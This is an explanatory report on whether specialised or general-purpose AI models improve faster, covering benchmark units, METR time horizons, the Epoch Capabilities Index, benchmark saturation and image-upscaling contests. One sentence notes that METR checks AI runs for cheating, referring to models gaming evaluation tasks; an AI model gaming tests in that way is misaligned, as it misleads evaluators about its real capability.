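# Specialised and general-purpose AI models: which improve faster, and what that implies for forecasts

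## What specialised and general-purpose models are, and how to compare their speed

Developers train or adapt a specialised AI model for a single domain, or for a single kind of input and output, such as enlarging photographs or working out the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. They train a general-purpose model on broad data and offer it for many unrelated tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general-purpose models. People who forecast AI often use progress in one kind to predict progress in the other. They take a sudden advance in biology as a sign of what chatbots will soon do, or steady improvement in chatbots as a sign of what is coming in medicine and engineering. Whether either inference is sound depends partly on which kind improves faster. Answering that requires deciding what counts as specialised and what "faster" means for tasks that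 have no common scale.

### How developers build each kind

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) separates the two kinds of model by how they are trained. The builder of a task-specific model starts with a task and collects examples of it, each pairing an input with the right answer, such as a loan application and whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until it reproduces those answers, in the hope that it will do as well on new inputs. This is called supervised learning. The builder of a general-purpose model starts without a particular task. The training program hides words in a huge body of text and adjusts the model until it fills the gaps well. This is called self-supervised learning because the right answers come from the text itself. To fill gaps in arbitrary sentences, the model has to form some internal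 representation of how words relate, which it later uses to translate, summarise or write code.

Whether a model is specialised or general-purpose depends on the breadth of its data and uses. Its training method is a good but fallible guide. Wang and colleagues concede that some self-supervised systems are built for one specific task, and a protein language model, which learns to fill gaps in protein sequences, is both self-supervised and narrow.

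*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building a leading general-purpose system. Developers first collect and filter data from across the internet. They then pre-train a base model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Next, they post-train the model, which includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward for good outputs. Finally, they join the model to other software, release it and keep updating it. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

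Generality here means the range of tasks a model can do, not how well it does them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes this distinction about "frontier" models, the most capable subset of general-purpose models. Regulators have found it hard to write range of tasks into a rule. Under the European Commission's working definition, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that only makes video clips would therefore qualify if its training exceeded that threshold.

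Experts also disagree about particular models. Kerry and Mishra (2025), in *The myth of the monolith*, use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure predictor, as their standard example of narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues list its third version as general-purpose because such models can also do related tasks, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. Some researchers prefer to grade generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a five-level scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed after criticising an earlier division into "narrow" and "general". A scale is probably more accurate, but comparing speeds requires a dividing line. AlphaFold belongs on the specialised side because, although it covers much of structural biology, it cannot do unrelated tasks such as drafting a letter.

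### Four things that people call specialised

The clearest case of a specialised model is a network that developers train from scratch on one kind of data. Examples include protein structure predictors and the weather model GraphCast. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes another, Mini-Enedina, which learned from physics simulations to analyse how beams bend. It has 37.5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while large language models typically have billions. The paper reports that Mini-Enedina analyses beam bending almost perfectly and can do nothing else.

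Much of a chess engine's strength comes from search. The program examines possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, while a learned network scores the resulting positions. An engine can get stronger through a better network, a better way of skipping hopeless moves, or faster processors, and its rating does not show which of these caused the improvement.

Developers also fine-tune general-purpose models for particular fields. Bengio and colleagues give the example of further training on a large collection of radiological images, and Kerry and Mishra mention Alibaba's versions of its Qwen model for mathematics and for code. Leitão Filho and colleagues regard pre-training on general data followed by fine-tuning as a weaker form of specialisation than training from scratch. Wang and colleagues hold that such a model is still general-purpose, since it relies on the representation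 that the broad training produced. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, but it affects how to interpret improvements in fine-tuned models. A fine-tuned model can improve because the fine-tuning or the underlying model got better, and only better fine-tuning is progress in specialising.

The loosest use of "specialised" covers products. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. A company can rent a general-purpose model, add instructions and a library of reference documents, and sell the result to hospitals or law firms as clinical or legal AI. When the supplier releases a stronger model, the product improves within days, although nobody has specialised the model. That improvement should count as general-purpose progress, not as evidence of how fast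 specialised AI improves.

So the clean comparison is between general-purpose models and systems that are either networks trained from scratch or engines built on search. Fine-tuned models and professional products help answer a separate question, how much specialising adds to a general model at a given date. Even general-purpose models lean somewhat towards one field or another. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated each model's overall capability from many tests, then looked for scores that differed from what the estimate predicted. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

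### Lead and rate of progress

People often confuse a model's lead with its rate of progress, but a specialised model can be far ahead and still be improving slowly. The lead is how far one model is ahead of another on a task at a given date. The rate of progress is how much the best result on a fixed test improves per year, in a stated unit.

Suppose a specialised model is 30 points ahead of the best general-purpose model on some test, and gains 2 points a year while the general-purpose model gains 8. The gap shrinks by 6 points a year and closes after five years. A study in year three would find the specialised model 12 points ahead. That finding would be correct, and useful to a hospital deciding which model to buy, but it would be misleading as a forecast for the next ten years, because the general-purpose model would catch up two years later and then pull ahead.

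Something similar happened in finance, where Bloomberg trained a specialised language model, BloombergGPT, that beat OpenAI's more general GPT-3 on tasks such as judging the sentiment of market news. According to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), GPT-4 then overtook BloombergGPT on specialised financial tasks while staying strong on everything else. This is only one case, and GPT-4 was trained with far more computing power, so the example is better evidence of how fast a specialised model can lose its lead than of how the two kinds of model compare given equal effort.

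A large gap in level can also occur with hardly any difference in rate. METR, a research organisation in California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted as the time a skilled person needs. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), models that operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking managed tasks only a fortieth to a hundredth as long as those they managed in software and mathematics, but the lengths were growing at a similar pace in both. If the gap is about 50 times and lengths double every four months, computer use would take between five and six doublings, or not quite two years, to reach today's level in software and mathematics. METR likewise describes computer use as about two years behind. Task length for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, compared with 2 to 6 months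 for the software and reasoning tests.

### Why rates on different tasks have no common unit

METR could make that comparison because it measured every field in the same unit, the time a task takes a human. Most fields use their own units, which can't be converted into one another. Engineers who restore images measure closeness to the original in decibels, protein researchers score how well a predicted backbone matches the measured one from 0 to 100, and chess players use rating points.

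The problem remains even when two tests share a unit. Suppose both report the percentage of questions answered correctly, and over one year the best score rises from 90% to 95% on test A and from 40% to 60% on test B.

| Way of counting | Test A: 90% to 95% | Test B: 40% to 60% | Which looks faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 5 | 20 | B, four times over |
| Share of errors removed | one half (10 to 5) | one third (60 to 40) | A |
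| Gain in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.81 | nearly equal |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, ln(p / (1 − p)). On test A they rise from ln 9 = 2.20 to ln 19 = 2.94, and on test B from −0.41 to +0.41.

All three measures are reasonable. Percentage points suit a user who values every extra correct answer equally. The share of errors removed suits a user for whom each error causes trouble, for example because someone has to find and fix it. The argument for log-odds is theoretical. As models get more capable, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which is flat while a test is too hard, steep in the middle and flat again when the test is too easy. Converting the scores to log-odds straightens that curve.

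Similar gains in log-odds can reflect different gains in capability. In Ho and colleagues' version of the S-curve, the log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the test's questions are spread in difficulty. A gain in capability is therefore the gain in log-odds divided by α. If test A has a slope of 2 and test B a slope of 1, the near-tie in log-odds becomes capability gains of 0.37 on A and 0.81 on B, so progress on B is more than twice as fast.

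Researchers can estimate the slopes only if the same models have scores on many of the same tests. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. That rule is sensible, but it excludes almost all specialised models, because a protein predictor, for example, cannot answer law exam questions. The same method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI gives each model a single score. The index therefore excludes AlphaFold and chess engines. Even for the models it covers, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by fixing the difficulty of one common-sense reasoning test at 0 and its slope at 1.

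*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, notes that nearly all published scores average the correct answers, which assumes that every question is equally informative about capability.

### Substitutes for a common unit

Since no natural unit exists, researchers have tried several stand-ins.

The most intuitive measure is the number of years AI takes to cross the human range, from the level of a beginner to that of the best players or experts. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, has compiled these times for several tasks. AI took about 49 years to cross the range in chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020), more than 30 in Go (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and about 20 in the video game StarCraft. It took only three years, from 2012 to 2015, for sorting photographs into categories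 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020).

These figures are less solid than they look. For the photographs, the "beginners" were five AI Impacts staff and friends, who scored between 74% and 89%, and the "trained human" was the better of two annotators. For chess, the starting date of 1957 comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. The end date is 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. Using 1997 instead, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, gives 40 years rather than 49. Often there is no data for the lower end of the range, because researchers tested the program only against experts. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* had the same problem. There is also no human range to cross when people cannot do the task, such as predicting a protein's structure from its sequence by eye.

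For general-purpose models, "the human range" also depends on which tests are included. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* placed groups of people on Ho and colleagues' scale and found that models passed average humans in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025. That gap of about three years would match the one for photographs. But the lab had first removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense ones. When it put them back, the average human scored above the experts, because ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for machines, while experts had mostly taken the opposite kind. The lab's follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), splits capability into four skills. As of August 2026, it places models above every human group on scientific knowledge but still below experts on abstract puzzles,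 so a single date for general-purpose AI crossing the human range would mean very little.

Training compute saved at equal performance is a more technical measure. Researchers compare how many arithmetic operations an old method and a new one need to reach the same score; if the new method needs a tenth as many, it counts as a tenfold gain. Operations are the same in every field, but the measured gain depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with that size: a switch to the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, and a better balance between model size and amount of data. The gains can seem endless when measured against one older method and disappear when measured against another. *The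 Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from this that the usual formula, in which capability is efficiency multiplied by compute, is misspecified. The dependence on scale is a serious defect for comparing specialised and general-purpose models, because many specialised models are small, and a gain that appears only in enormous training runs would show up for general-purpose models but not for these small ones.

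Rating points come from games or other contests in which one system's output beats another's. In the Elo system, a gap of 100 points means that the stronger side should score about 64% against the weaker, and 400 points means about 91%. This holds at any level of play, and ratings have no maximum in principle. AI Impacts knew of no upper bound for chess in 2020, when the best engine was rated 3558 and the human record was 2882. However, a rating describes a player only relative to the pool of opponents. A 100-point gap implies a 64% score both among chess engines and among chatbots that people vote on, but the two gaps are not otherwise comparable. How often one side wins also depends on the rules and the voters, and a field where draws or ties are common will show smaller gaps for the same improvement in skill.

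Another approach is to hold performance fixed and track the price. If a level of service that cost ten dollars last year costs one dollar now, something has improved tenfold, and money provides a common unit for comparison. This approach requires knowing which AI models perform equally well, but capability is known far more precisely for some models than for others. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds an index of this kind, and the standard errors of its capability estimates range from 0.033 to 3.337 across 782 models. Prices also fall for reasons unrelated to better models, such as cheaper chips or a price war. Many specialised models have no price to track, because a university gives them away or a manufacturer builds them into a camera.

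The time horizon, METR's measure, is the best of the stand-ins for office work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in expert human time, that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For each model METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length t:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

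At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power a/b. The unit is easy to understand and applies to any task that people can be timed on.

The time-horizon measure works only where longer tasks are harder for the machine. METR found that this holds well for competitive programming but hardly at all for questions about videos, where a longer video barely lowered the success rate. The Tesla figure came from a different method, so it is less comparable with the software figures than it looks. Even within software, difficulty rises unevenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it scarcely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one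 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a factor of ten and they look the same on METR's chart. METR now calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Like the human range, the measure also fails for the most typical specialised tasks, such as sharpening a photograph by adding the right value to each of a million pixels, which a person could not do in any amount of time.

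### Ceilings, and fields chosen because they leapt

Tests with a maximum score usually have a ceiling below 100%, because some official answers are wrong or, in the sciences, because the measurements behind them contain error. Ho and colleagues note that scores also have a floor, since guessing alone earns 25% on questions with four options.

These limits can reverse a comparison. If 4% of test A's answer key is wrong, a perfect model would score 96%. The rise from 90% to 95% would then cut avoidable errors from 6% of questions to 1%, a reduction of five sixths rather than one half. Measured as a share of the reachable range, A's gain in log-odds would be 1.85 instead of 0.75, more than twice B's gain of 0.81. If test B is multiple choice with four options, correcting for guessing would raise its gain to 1.25. Few benchmarks publish an error rate for their answers, so analysts rarely know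 which calculation to use.

A field can appear to stall when its performance nears the maximum possible. Handwritten digit recognition is an old example. The best error rate on MNIST, the standard dataset, was 0.7 to 0.8% in 1998 and 0.4% five years later, according to *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017). It then took about fifteen more years to reach 0.21%. The methods may have stopped improving, but there were also very few legible digits left to get right.

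This probably counts against specialised models more than general ones. A narrow field that keeps one test for decades, so that new results stay comparable with old ones, will spend much of that time on the flat top of the S-curve. Developers of general-purpose models replace a test as soon as scores level off, so their models are usually measured on the steep part. A test can also mislead at the bottom of the curve, where the score stays flat through years of real progress and then jumps. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, although GPT-2 was much better.

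The choice of field can distort a comparison as much as the choice of unit. People tend to ask about specialised AI because some field has just made news. If ten narrow fields each gain 2 points in an ordinary year and 20 points in one year out of ten, their long-run rate is 3.8 points a year. Someone who picks a field that has just had its 20-point year and looks at its last two years will find a rate of 11 points a year. That figure is accurate for those two years, but it is nearly three times what any of the ten fields can sustain. The record for sorting photographs can mislead in the same way. AI Impacts counts three years to cross the human range, but more than 14 years from the first attempts to the level of a beginner, and an account that starts in 2012 leaves out that earlier period.

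Selection also favours general-purpose models. METR suspects that researchers build benchmarks in areas where they expect progress within months, and that benchmark tasks are easy to train on because they take few resources to run and score. If so, the rapid doublings in software and mathematics overstate what the same models achieve across work in general. Because selection affects both sides, anyone comparing them should at least fix the list of fields and the starting year before looking at the results, and keep the fields that showed little progress.

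## How fast general-purpose models have improved

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are the two main running measures of the best general-purpose models. Progress on both has been faster since 2024 than before, but how much faster depends heavily on the starting date and the data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index uses the S-curve of Ho and colleagues. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together, by finding the values that best reproduce the scores in its collection. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the collection covers 59 benchmarks, and 264 models have index values. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any upward trend has to come from the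 scores.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a switch in November 2026 to a Bayesian version, which produces a range of plausible values for each model. Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end are weak evidence of capability. Epoch then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Because these two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

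The same gain on the index can raise scores a lot on one benchmark and only a little on another, so scores on one benchmark can jump while the index rises steadily. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and the ARC-AGI visual puzzles. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 index points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, roughly the recent pace, that would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

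The table below gives selected record holders from a series that Epoch AI compiled before the change of method.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | anchor |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
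| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The newest figure for the frontier is 174, from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122 instead of 126, probably because of the new method, so the 174 is not directly comparable with the values above.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found gains of 14 points a year since September 2024 for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, and 6 points a year for models without that training. The two results are consistent, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

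The earlier rate is less reliable than the later one. Epoch's data go back to December 2021, and Epoch advises caution with anything before 2023. From GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024, the record rose by only 1.4 points in 13 months, well inside the margin of error. Most of the growth behind the 8 points a year must therefore have come before GPT-4 or with it. An analyst who started at GPT-4's release would find almost no progress for a year and then a very sharp acceleration. Epoch's test also assumes that the rate changed on a single date, and Epoch acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual.

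*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a deeper objection, that equal steps on the index need not be equal increases in ability. It compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the intervals, so the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. It adds that researchers build benchmarks with existing models in view, so the acceleration of 2024 may be an artefact of measurement. Epoch AI replies in part that the scale is linear in theory, and that changes in slope are meaningful even though absolute values are not. GPT-4's apparent move from 126 to 122 supports the objection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, so the move doubles the gap between the two models from about 4 points to 8, although neither model has changed. The order of the models is much more certain than the claim that progress nearly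 doubled in speed.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks in human working time, a unit that does not depend on a statistical scale in the same way. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. They average about five years of experience but have no prior knowledge of the project, so a "two-hour task" takes a new hire two hours, and often takes less time for someone who knows the code. METR then connects the AI model to software tools and runs it six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. After checking the runs for cheating, METR fits its curve to the results and reads off the 50% horizon.

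A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons are also much shorter when the user needs more reliability. In METR's first set of tasks, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. At that rate, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

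METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on a larger set of tasks. The new estimates were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

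These values are rough. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the older tasks, so changing the tasks alone raised it by more than half. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent values by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

Several doubling times are in circulation, and they imply very different amounts of growth per year.

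| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Data |
|---|---|---|
| about 7 months | 3.3 times | METR's first tasks, models released from 2019 to early 2025 |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | METR's larger set of tasks, models since 2023 |
| 4.2 months | 7.2 times | UK AI Security Institute's estimate for METR's 80% horizon |
| 89 days | 17 times | METR's larger set of tasks, models since 2024 |

The seven-month figure comes from METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR warned in the abstract that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. The institute's figure comes from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

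The seven-month doubling time understates how fast models have improved in recent years, because it averages those years with a slower period. The 89-day estimate is based on at most fourteen models, and its data start in 2024, so it leaves out the year after GPT-4, when Epoch's index barely moved. METR's correction changes the 89-day estimate little. If it lowered the newest values by 20% and left the oldest unchanged, the doubling time would lengthen to about 93 days.

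The most defensible estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon is about four months. The longer window since 2023 supports it, and so does a rough conversion from Epoch's index. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling every 4.3 months. The conversion is more a consistency check than independent evidence, since both groups measure many of the same models. Epoch AI also finds that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's horizons accelerated by only 40%, in October of that year.

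METR's tasks are now too short to measure the latest models reliably. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the point at which the fitted curve falls to 50% lies beyond the data, and small changes in the curve or in a few tasks can move it by many hours. METR therefore distrusts values above 16 hours, and its horizons cannot show whether progress after early 2026 kept to the four-month pace, sped up or slowed down.

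### How long hard tests have lasted

Single benchmarks become too easy even faster. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate, meaning that the best models score near the maximum, within one to three years. Two tests designed to be especially hard show how quickly this can happen and how often the test changes in the meantime.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated 14 months after its launch.

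The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version of FrontierMath, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after the audit described in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Faulty problems could have held scores down before the audit, but they cannot account for most of the rise. If 42% of Tier 4 problems had errors, as in the whole collection, and every error made a problem impossible to solve, a perfect model could still have scored 58% on the first version, while the best model scored about 5%.

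ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts the player into small game-like environments without explaining the rules. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs. People can solve all the environments. When the test was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, according to ARC Prize's revised paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July.

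In September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores came from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The lower score came from the standard harness that ARC Prize uses for all developers' models, and ARC Prize treats it as the comparable one. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. On the standard harness, the best score rose from almost nothing to over 60% in under six months, and the test was not saturated.

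ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. The efficient play may help explain why scores rose so fast, because a model that grasps a new game gains most of the available points at once. It also makes ARC-AGI-3 a poor guide to the pace of progress in general, for the same reason that the steep slope of the ARC-AGI puzzles makes them a poor guide.

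### Progress in different fields

The best evidence on whether general-purpose models improve at the same speed in every field is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* The comparison relies almost entirely on published scores from nine existing benchmarks. METR worked out how long the tasks take people and fitted the same kind of curve it uses for its own tasks, adjusting for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

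METR could estimate how strongly difficulty rises with task length for benchmarks that publish separate scores for easy and hard questions. For benchmarks with only an overall score, it assumed that difficulty rises at the average rate found in its own tasks, then solved for the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut gave estimates within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if, for most models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%, a rule that excluded the video tests.

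| Field and test | Source of the human times | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software (METR's own tasks) | Mostly timed professionals | about 4 months since 2024 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | A researcher's rule of thumb | within 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME) | Estimates from the exam's three-hour limit | about 3 months |
| Mathematics problems (MATH) | A researcher timing himself on a sample | within 2 to 6 months |
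| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Experts' estimates supplied with the test | within 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld, WebArena) | Recorded human demonstrations | similar to the above |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Distance between driver interventions | about 20 months |

The figures for how long tasks take humans are often informal. For the mathematics problems, for example, METR's Thomas Kwa answered 28 questions and got 24 right. METR calls the individual results noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern, which is exponential or slightly faster growth in every field it could measure.

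Tesla's driving software is the only specialised system in the table, and it improved the slowest. METR used crowdsourced records of how far the cars travel before the driver intervenes, and converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the risk of an intervention is constant, the chance of driving for time t without one is e^(−t/k), where k is the average time between interventions. The horizon is the time at which that chance falls to one half, which is k × ln 2, so an average of 60 minutes between interventions gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. Tesla's horizon doubled every 20 months, which multiplies it by about 1.5 a year, while doubling every four months would multiply it by 8.

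The slow doubling in Tesla's driving data is weak evidence against the idea that specialised systems improve faster. METR thinks that Waymo, a rival, is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the data do not track the best driving system. Drivers may also use the software on harder roads as they come to trust it, which would hide some of the improvement. Most importantly, the driving data come from public roads, while all the other data come from benchmarks, which are easier to train for. The slow doubling could reflect that difference rather than specialisation.

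In 2025 METR could not say whether fields where AI had short time horizons would catch up or stagnate, because operating a computer was nearly the only such field it had data on. Results since then point to catching up. When the best AI systems completed a little over 40% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, a test of computer use, Epoch AI noted that people complete about 73%, in a median time of 112 seconds. Newer versions of the test include longer tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 while working for roughly 40 minutes per task, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 89.3% on part of version 2.1. These are the developers' own figures on different versions, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

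### Whether one number can describe a general-purpose model

General-purpose models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is necessary for a single index to suit them. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

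Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the difference between models as possible. The analysis found one large component, which Epoch interprets as general capability. The second was barely larger than the components in random data of the same shape. Models that score high on it are good at carrying out tasks with software tools but weak at vision, and perhaps at mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models tend to have this profile, hence the title.

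Researchers have not agreed on how many factors explain differences in models' test scores. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilic (2023), who found a single general factor, with Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The answer depends on which tests the analysis includes, and nobody has shown that existing benchmarks cover all the abilities that matter.

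The correlations also depend on the span of time covered. Epoch AI cautions that sparse data over many years inflate them, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model at both chemistry and poetry, so the two skills will correlate even if their only connection is that developers improved both. Comparing models released at about the same time is more informative, and the correlations between their skills should be lower.

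Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. Correlated abilities can also improve at different speeds. If each new model gains 10 points on a mathematics test and 2 points on an image test, the two tests will rank the models in the same order, although the mathematics scores are rising five times as fast.

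Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but they cannot be used to compare how fast models improve in each field. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each index is scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is unusually good at mathematics for its general level, but tracking these scores for years would not show whether models had improved faster in mathematics than in everything else.

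The evidence that general-purpose models perform unevenly across tasks is stronger than the evidence that they improve at uneven speeds. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the best score on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing programs from scratch, was 56% in July. Results from Epoch's new test based on a board game suggested that models struggle to learn from experience. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of whole freelance projects, which is less than half its score at operating a computer. The other models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 17.9% and 21.3% on the freelance projects, so even this weak area may be improving quickly.

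METR found that its software results were much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. In November 2026 Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

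## How fast image upscalers have improved

Image upscaling has one of the cleaner records of progress in a specialised field. NTIRE, a yearly workshop on image restoration, runs a contest to enlarge photographs fourfold. The contest has used the same task, 100 test images and main score since 2023, whereas the tests for general-purpose models change every year or two.

### The task and the decibel score

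The organisers take photographs about 2,000 pixels long from the DIV2K collection. They shrink each one to a quarter of its width and height by bicubic interpolation, a standard formula that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. Contestants receive the small images and have to restore the large ones, which stay hidden.

Each pixel of the small image replaces 16 in the original, and many different originals shrink to the same small image. A grey patch could come from a plain wall or from a fabric with very fine black and white stripes. Anwar, Khan and Barnes (2019), in *A Deep Journey into Super-resolution*, call the problem ill-posed for this reason. A network therefore has to learn from other photographs which originals are likely.

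The main score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here 255 is the highest brightness a pixel can have, and MSE is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the restored pixels and the true ones. The organisers compare brightness only, ignore a four-pixel border, and average the PSNR of the 100 images. A perfect copy would have an infinite PSNR, but shrinking an image destroys information, so the highest achievable PSNR is lower, and nobody knows what it is.

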